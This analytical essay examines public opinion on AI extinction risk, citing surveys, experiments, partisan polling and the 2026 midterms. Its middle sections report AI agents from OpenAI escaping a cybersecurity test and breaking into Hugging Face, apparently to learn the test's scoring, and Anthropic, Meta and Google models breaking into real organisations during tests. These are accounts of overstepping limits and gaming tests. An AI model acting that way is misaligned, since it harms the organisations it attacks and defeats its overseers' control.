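People may expect automation in general but make an exception for their own jobs. In a 2015 Pew survey, about two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work now done by humans within 50 years, yet 80% of workers expected their own occupation to still exist in much the same form. This could be wishful thinking, but workers also know the difficult parts of their own jobs better than they know the difficult parts of other people's.

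Losing a job to a machine may hurt people's pride less than losing it to a person. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found in 2019 that people generally preferred other workers to be replaced by humans rather than robots. When they imagined losing their own jobs, more of them preferred the robot, apparently because they compared themselves with it less. So people may not necessarily feel that a threat to human standing threatens their own. The experiments on human uniqueness described earlier showed that people reacted to AI's progress by changing what they valued about being human. None of this research shows that hurt pride makes people deny a takeoff.

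### How people think about extinction

Some people who warn about superintelligence think it could end humanity, and are puzzled that the public does not treat this as more urgent. Denial may be one reason, but the public also judges extinction differently from people who study it.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority, including 83% of the British sample, ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between nobody dying and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying.

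The step from no deaths to 80% of people dying is larger in number of deaths than the step from 80% to 100%. But humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, while extinction would also destroy everything that might have come afterwards. Someone who gives this future enough weight will think the step from 80% to 100% is worse. Only 23% of the British participants who answered this second question thought so.

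| What participants considered | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

*Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one.*

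The increase for sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. The rest of the pattern held in both countries, and it suggests that people focus on the victims and think little about the lost future unless reminded of it. Without any reminder, 86% of people already devoted to preventing such disasters thought the last step was worse. They and the public may therefore agree about the danger from AI but disagree about its importance. Philosophers disagree about how much possible future people matter, so the public's answer isn't a mistake in reasoning.

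Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people do not dismiss the possibility of human extinction. The median American put the chance of it happening this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But when asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become society's top priority, Americans gave a median answer of 30% and Chinese participants gave 40%. Americans ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

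The researchers then tried to change these priorities. They had some participants first consider a risk to a city of one million people, which made the stakes of extinction clearer. These participants' median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did.

In another experiment, by Coleman and colleagues, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and learned that even unlikely disasters can deserve priority. Surprisingly, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training. Solution aversion could produce this result, because people who learn that a small risk may call for large sacrifices have a reason to report a lower probability.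 But the training may also have made them more careful with probabilities, and the researchers did not set out to distinguish these explanations.

Helplessness may also matter. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8 and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. Theusch said much the same about AI: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

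Some people resist talk of superintelligence because they fear it will draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people have only a fixed amount of worry, warnings about extinction will make them worry less about other problems.

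Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also thought AI was somewhat more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, such readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p*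 = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

These experiments measured individuals' opinions right after they read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator has limited staff and a newspaper has limited space on its front page, but people's capacity for worry may not be limited in the same way. For example, Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that as Covid spread, people posted less about climate change but did not become less worried about it.

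Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments' attention has shifted to extreme risks, citing a British taskforce devoted to them. It also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, so a law can cover both. *Nature*'s editors could be right about some institutions, but the evidence gives individuals little reason to ignore one danger to keep caring about another.

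### Organised doubt

Companies sometimes create doubt deliberately. From the 1950s, tobacco firms promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with global warming. In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked whether the same could happen with AI. He distinguished doubt expressed to further understanding from doubt expressed for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation.

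Baum found only hints at the time that people were politicising doubt about superintelligence. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field from another collapse in funding, and some technology executives had a financial reason to call AI harmless. But nobody was running advertising campaigns to spread doubt, and only two of the 45 projects in a survey of work on artificial general intelligence dismissed the risks. He thought politicised doubt could grow if regulation threatened large profits. He took no position on whether superintelligence was possible, and accepted that much of the doubt was honest.

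Regulation now threatens large profits, but the industry has mostly not followed the tobacco companies' example. Its leaders say that superintelligence is coming and argue about what governments should do. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". One of its early targets for the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir, not his views on AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. This money may well change the law, but little of it seems intended to persuade voters that AI will stop improving.

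The clearest public denial has come from politics. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", then met technology leaders and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He had also called climate change a hoax. He says he opposes a slowdown because it would give China an advantage, but that objection would apply even if the danger were real. The warnings could still be mistaken, but a hoax requires people to say what they know is false. That is hard to believe of Good and Turing, who raised the danger decades before anyone could profit from it, or of Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth by speaking freely.

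### What the companies gain from warning

Other critics accept that the companies' warnings may be sincere but point out that they also benefit the companies. Warnings can draw attention to a company's products and lead to costly safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. Talk of future machines may also help a company avoid awkward questions about its current ones.

There is some evidence for this suspicion, and voters of both parties share it. In a December 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) grants that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract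 people from current harms. But it offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT impressed people. It also points out that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff discouraged all kinds of criticism. A company trying to spread fear of superintelligence for its own benefit would have had no reason to silence employees who shared that fear.

The economist Bruce Yandle used laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain how a rule can have both principled and selfish supporters. Baptists wanted the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they shut their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A company's warning is more credible if the company supports rules that would cost it more than its rivals, and less credible if it already follows the rules it supports.

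### Party differences in 2026

Americans of both parties started out similarly worried about AI. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Respondents also favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by 56% to 14%. The next year, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over racing ahead, as TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported. Solution aversion would predict more doubt among Republicans, since regulation was already the usual remedy.

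Republicans had been somewhat more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level, according to the Pew analysis *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The parties differed more in the autumn 2026 polls for ABC and The Washington Post and by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago. The last row of the table gives Pew's 2022 result on climate change for comparison.

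| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | Autumn 2026 | 40% | 24% |
| AI is bad for society | Autumn 2026 | 63% | 47% |
| AI is developing too fast | Autumn 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| High risk that AI increases inequality | Autumn 2026 | 66% | 36% |
| Climate change is a major threat to the country | 2022 | 78% | 23% |

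Democrats and Republicans differ by 16 points on extinction from AI and 22 on the pace of AI development, compared with 55 on climate change. Their largest difference over AI, 30 points, is about inequality, which they argued about long before AI. Most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Early that year, majorities of both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

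The parties disagree more about how to regulate AI than about the aim. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. So far Republicans seem to be rejecting some of the remedies more than the claim that there is a problem, whereas in Campbell and Kay's experiment they also doubted the problem.

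Some of the difference between the parties depends on who is in power. In late 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under Trump, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, though confidence among Americans as a whole had barely changed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats also became more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Views that depend on who is president could reverse again at the next change of government, whereas the split over climate change has outlasted several presidents.

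That split also started small. In the late 1990s, about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Over the next decade the parties' leaders took opposite sides, and by 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said the effects had begun, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Few Americans yet think either party is better at handling AI, so most voters have no settled party position to defend. That could change if Republican politicians adopt Trump's word "hoax" and Democratic politicians champion a slowdown.

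## What incidents and warnings did to public opinion

Most influences on belief described so far work slowly, but one alarming event might change many minds at once. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and by September some people who build AI were warning publicly that it could kill everyone. Pollsters surveyed Americans before and after these events, so we can estimate how much opinion moved.

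### Why an event can succeed where a trend fails

An event gives people a particular day on which to change their minds, which a steady trend does not. Because everyone hears about it at the same time, they also find out how others react. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, with the harm concentrated on a particular place or group. His definition also requires that the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

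Birkland found that such events rarely change policy by themselves. It helps if an organised group already wants a change and can use the event to argue for it. Earthquakes influenced debate in Congress more than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers were organised to press for earthquake precautions, while few people pressed for hurricane precautions. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

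People who worry about AI hope for something similar from a warning shot, a limited AI failure that shows a larger danger before the larger harm occurs. But an oil spill directly shows the damage oil spills do, while a warning shot is only indirect evidence of the larger danger. When AI agents break into a company, people can see that AI is able to break into companies, but they have to accept a further argument to conclude that a much more capable AI could permanently escape human control.

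Public alarm after an event may not last. In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve it. They gradually learn how much money or sacrifice a solution would require. Many become discouraged or bored, and attention moves to another problem. Downs thought this was most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem and its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority. He added that agencies and programmes set up during the alarm often outlive it.

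### The comet that hit Jupiter

Officials began to take asteroid impacts more seriously after a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. By the early 1990s, most scientists already accepted that an impact had probably killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes to find large asteroids that might hit Earth. The plan got little money. Astronomers complained that the subject had a "giggle factor" because it sounded like science fiction.

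In March 1993 Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet that Jupiter's gravity had torn into about twenty pieces. Astronomers soon worked out that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994, so observatories around the world were watching when they did. The pieces were at most a kilometre or two across, yet some left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a catalogue of every comet and asteroid over a kilometre wide whose orbit crosses the Earth's. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of asteroids that size within ten years, and it reached that goal only a few years late.

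The Earth was in no more danger after the collision than before it. Jupiter is a far larger target with much stronger gravity, so a hit there is weak evidence of how often comets hit us. The collision mattered mainly because a real impact, with photographs, made the subject harder to laugh at. The astronomers also had a plan ready, as Birkland's account would suggest. A search for asteroids costs only a few million dollars a year and no industry loses money from it, so the public never had to face the discouraging costs that Downs described.

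Even in this easy case, four years passed between a committee's request and a firm goal. During that time, Hollywood made two films about impacts and astronomers briefly warned that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, so the comet was not the only influence. Congress later asked NASA for a harder search, to find 90% of objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline. Slowing AI would cost its developers far more than a telescope survey costs.

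### The break-ins and the warnings

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test would be scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. Meta and Google disclosed similar cases, and another involved a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

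These break-ins only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were sudden and suggested greater harm to come. But they did not hurt a group the public could easily picture, as an oil spill hurts fishermen, and the public did not learn of them at once. Some of the Anthropic break-ins dated back to April. People could also disagree about whether agents attacking a company for a test score were an example of AI pursuing a goal nobody intended, or whether the company that built the test had simply made it leaky.

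The warnings followed in September, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. In the poll that The Straits Times reports, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

### The same questions, before and after

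Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question before and after, and few pollsters had asked theirs before July. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026.

| Question | April 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
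|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | not asked | 53% |
| Quinnipiac: more good than harm in my daily life | 38% | 34% | not asked | 34% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society | not asked | under 39% | 36% | 39% |

Quinnipiac found a large shift against AI, but it happened before the break-ins. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. The share without an opinion meanwhile fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the change may have come from people who had been undecided. From March to September, the share expecting harm fell by two points. The two samples had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, which gives a margin of nearly five on the difference, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The summer's events could have had a small effect,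 but a large one is unlikely unless something else was making people more favourable to AI at the same time.

Reuters and Ipsos found a rise of three points from August to September, to the highest level since they began asking. With 1,277 respondents in September and perhaps a similar number in August, a difference of up to four points could easily be due to chance. The record high is also weak evidence of a change in opinion. If opinion had stayed the same and the pollsters had asked every month from March to September, the September result would still have had a one in seven chance of being the highest.

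A survey by Bentley University and Gallup also suggests that opinion had turned earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. The results came out at the end of July, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before OpenAI's part in the break-in became known. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that, which fits poorly with the idea that people grow steadily more alarmed as AI improves.

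The format of a question can affect poll results more than several months of news. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% said a positive one, and half were unsure or did not answer. A few weeks later, nearly everyone chose a side in an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good, according to The Pulse of NH. Someone who compared the results without looking at the questions would think that opinion had worsened sharply in a month.

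### How many people fear for humanity

Majorities told pollsters that AI endangered humanity long before any AI agent carried out a break-in. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported one such result six months after ChatGPT appeared. Government Technology reports another, apparently from the August 2025 survey of 4,446 adults described in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

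Two polls came soon after the warnings of September 2026. Politico's poll surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay, as reported in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
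|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post, autumn 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

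The questions all differ, so the table cannot show a trend, but it does show how much the answers depend on wording. Within a few weeks, between a third and three-quarters of Americans seemed to fear for humanity's survival, depending on whether the pollster asked about a "high risk" or about concern over what AI "could potentially" do. Politico's majority depends on the 26% who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the total is 37%, made up of 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That is close to the 33% in the ABC poll, but a headline like The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also includes those who saw a moderate risk.

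Seventeen percent of Americans say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, but they behave more calmly than we would expect if they all believed it. Some of them probably mean it. Others may be choosing the strongest available answer to express their dislike of AI, or may be thinking of a time long after their own deaths.

### What the answers say about belief

The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival do not necessarily expect self-improving AI soon, since the question was about "future AI systems" and gave no date. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster in the next century can reasonably be very concerned.

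Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it, even though the news that summer had been about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. People can fear a terrorist using today's AI without believing in a takeoff.

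Pollsters seem not to have asked the public whether AI will soon do the research that produces better AI. The closest poll is by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built. But even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could give the second answer, because it is only about what would happen if it were built. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about the pace of progress in April and May 2026, the public's answers were years later than the experts'. Nobody appears to have repeated that question since the break-ins,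 although doing so would be the most direct test of whether the break-ins changed what people believe.

### Slower, but not stopped

Concern has turned into support for slower development, though most people do not want AI to end. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Reuters and Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue.

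Again, much of this support was there before the summer. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from the beginning of the year in which six in ten voters said that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In May, 71% said much the same to The Economist and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the autumn, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the speed about right and 8% too slow, the Los Angeles Times reports. The wordings differ slightly, but the autumn figure lies between the two earlier ones and shows no sign of a jump.

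Three years earlier, in September 2023, Vox reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, and that 67% would restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies might then fall behind China. The AI Policy Institute ran this poll too, and people may answer differently when they have to give something up. If most people already wanted AI slowed down, the break-ins could change fewer minds. They may still have made existing supporters care more, but a question about whether someone agrees would not measure that.

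The CBS poll suggests why support for a slowdown could weaken. Most respondents thought the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and has to do it faster than China. They also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from it. Many people therefore want AI development to slow down but also want America to move faster than China, and these wishes conflict unless China slows down too. Downs would expect some enthusiasm for a slowdown to disappear once politicians spell out what people would have to give up.

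### Outside the United States

Many Russians also worry about losing control of AI. The polling firm Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 and asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) says that more than 60% called them justified, but its figures (18% definitely and 41% probably) add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Without an earlier survey, we cannot tell whether the events of the summer affected these views.

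Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, with 68% of people over 60 thinking the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In America, young people are more negative. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. The questions are different, though, and young Americans may be thinking more about their job prospects than about runaway machines.

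Concern also varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea were. The survey took place a year before the break-ins, and comparable surveys from Europe and Asia since then are hard to find. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* found that, on average across 32 countries, 54% of people said AI products had already changed their lives and 66% expected a greater effect in the next three to five years. Those expecting a greater effect could have been thinking of better chatbots as easily as a takeoff.

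### The November midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November gave Americans a chance to act on their opinions about AI, which came up mostly through the issue of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run it. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

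CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Voters in an exit poll can call every issue a major factor, and about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

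A vote against a data centre is also weak evidence of what someone thinks about superintelligence. Talking Points Memo describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. One of these people wanted AI "proven safe" before it was deployed on a large scale, which is close to what the September warnings were about. But most opponents would presumably object to any large, noisy building that used as much water and power.

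It is unclear how many votes the issue changed. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link remained when the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey recorded voting intentions in August, and voters who were already angry with President Trump may have turned against data centres partly because he championed them. Democrats also benefited from Trump's 38% approval rating, high prices and a war with Iran that most voters thought was a mistake.

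Downs's essay may explain why data centres became the AI issue of the election. People notice their electricity bill every month, and they can oppose a new data centre at a town meeting. The July break-in harmed very few Americans, and no measure on the ballot would have prevented another. If he is right, interest in escaped agents will fade sooner than interest in data centres, unless more incidents occur. Two months of polls are not enough to tell whether he is.

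### An evening at Harvard

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the same people twice in one evening, whereas national polls compare different groups at different times. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

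About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The average rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterward and six chose a lower one.

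Newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject, raised their estimates the most, by 12 points on average, compared with three points among people who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, though ten people are too few to draw much of a conclusion about experts. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not have more room to rise.

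The audience was not representative of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question did not assume that nobody would interfere with the companies.

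The shift is too lopsided to be chance, but there was no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on something else. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the speaker hoped for, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The second survey took place immediately after the talk, so it didn't measure how long the new opinions lasted. At most, the study shows that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of willing listeners who are new to the subject, whereas most Americans only saw headlines.

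### What moved opinion

The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's polls had happened by March, so the break-ins of July 2026 cannot have caused it. Fear for jobs is the most obvious possible cause. Between the same two polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found in June that 53% feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

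However, two opinions can rise together without one causing the other. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, but people who already dislike AI may be more willing to believe that it will take jobs. Other events may also have affected opinion. In *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, Birnbaum mentions the fights over data centres and a warning from Amodei that AI would disrupt the job market in an "unusually painful" way. The effect of Amodei's warning is hard to separate from the fear for jobs, because the warning was about jobs.

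The causes are even harder to separate after July. The people who issued warnings in September knew about the break-ins, journalists reported the two together, and the next national polls came within days. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, news of the July break-in could already have influenced the August result, but Amodei's essay could affect only September's. The rise from August to September, if real, is therefore weak evidence that the warnings affected opinion more than the incident did.

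The public's fears are consistent with the break-ins having had some effect. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than for job losses (65%) or any other danger. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* had reported that voters were most negative about AI's effect on privacy and jobs. But the Fox results did not include hacking, so hacking might already have been the top fear then.

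An experiment could separate these causes better than more polls. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the Hugging Face break-in, an executive's warning, lost jobs, a data centre, or nothing about AI, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about extinction. They would need to ask people how worried they are and when they expect AI to take over AI research, then ask again a month later. The first answers would show whether an incident changes people's expectations or only their level of worry, and the later ones would show whether Downs was right that interest fades.

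## Why governments, companies and markets respond slowly

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and several heads of AI companies had said much the same. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December. Officials and executives who do nothing about a warning may disbelieve it, or they may believe it and still have reasons not to act.

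### The cost of acting alone

Suppose a government or company thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause it to lose $100 million. Its expected loss is $10 million, so a precaution that costs $5 million and removes the risk entirely is worth paying for.

But one country or company can rarely remove the whole danger, because others keep building AI. If acting alone removes only 30% of the danger, the expected gain is 30% of 10, or 3, which is less than the cost of 5. The institution believes exactly what it did before, but acting no longer pays. In general, acting pays only if

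*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of the loss, *L* its size, *r* the share of the danger that acting removes, and *C* the cost of acting. With *r* at 30%, *p* would have to exceed 16.7% before acting alone was worthwhile. Better evidence of danger raises *p*, but an agreement with rivals, which raises *r*, could do as much to make an institution act.

Suppose three such institutions each face the same loss, and each can remove 30% of the danger. If all three act, they remove 90%, so each gains 9 at a cost of 5. But any one of them would do better to let the other two act, because it would gain 6 at no cost. All three may therefore do nothing, although each would prefer that all acted. A law that binds all three would solve this problem, so an executive can sincerely ask for rules that the company doesn't adopt on its own.

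An institution may also count only the part of the loss it would bear. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people a disaster kills, so *L* can be much smaller for the company than for everyone else.

### Waiting for proof

Institutions often demand proof before they pay for a precaution, and this can be sensible. In the example, acting now costs 5. An institution that waits until it knows whether the danger is real will have to pay that 5 in only one case out of ten. If *q* is the chance that action will then come too late, waiting has an expected cost of

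0.1 × (5 + 100*q*).

This is less than 5 as long as *q* is below 45%. *q* may be small if the danger builds over decades, but it could be large if takeoff lasts a year or two. So two officials who agree on the chance of disaster can disagree about waiting if they expect takeoff to happen at different speeds.

Governments sometimes act long after the evidence is good. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain began to regulate the dust in 1931, after a government study confirmed that it caused lung disease, but did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos was cheap and useful, and for decades officials thought they could manage the danger without a ban.

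### Procedure, divided responsibility and elections

Legislatures are slow even when some members want to act quickly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it might not cover the break-in that prompted it, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and only to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

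Responsibility for AI is also divided. Lieu's bill would give emergency powers to Homeland Security, while a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give them to the Department of Commerce. State and federal politicians disagree about who should make the rules. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed, although its author, Doug Fiefia, belongs to the president's party.

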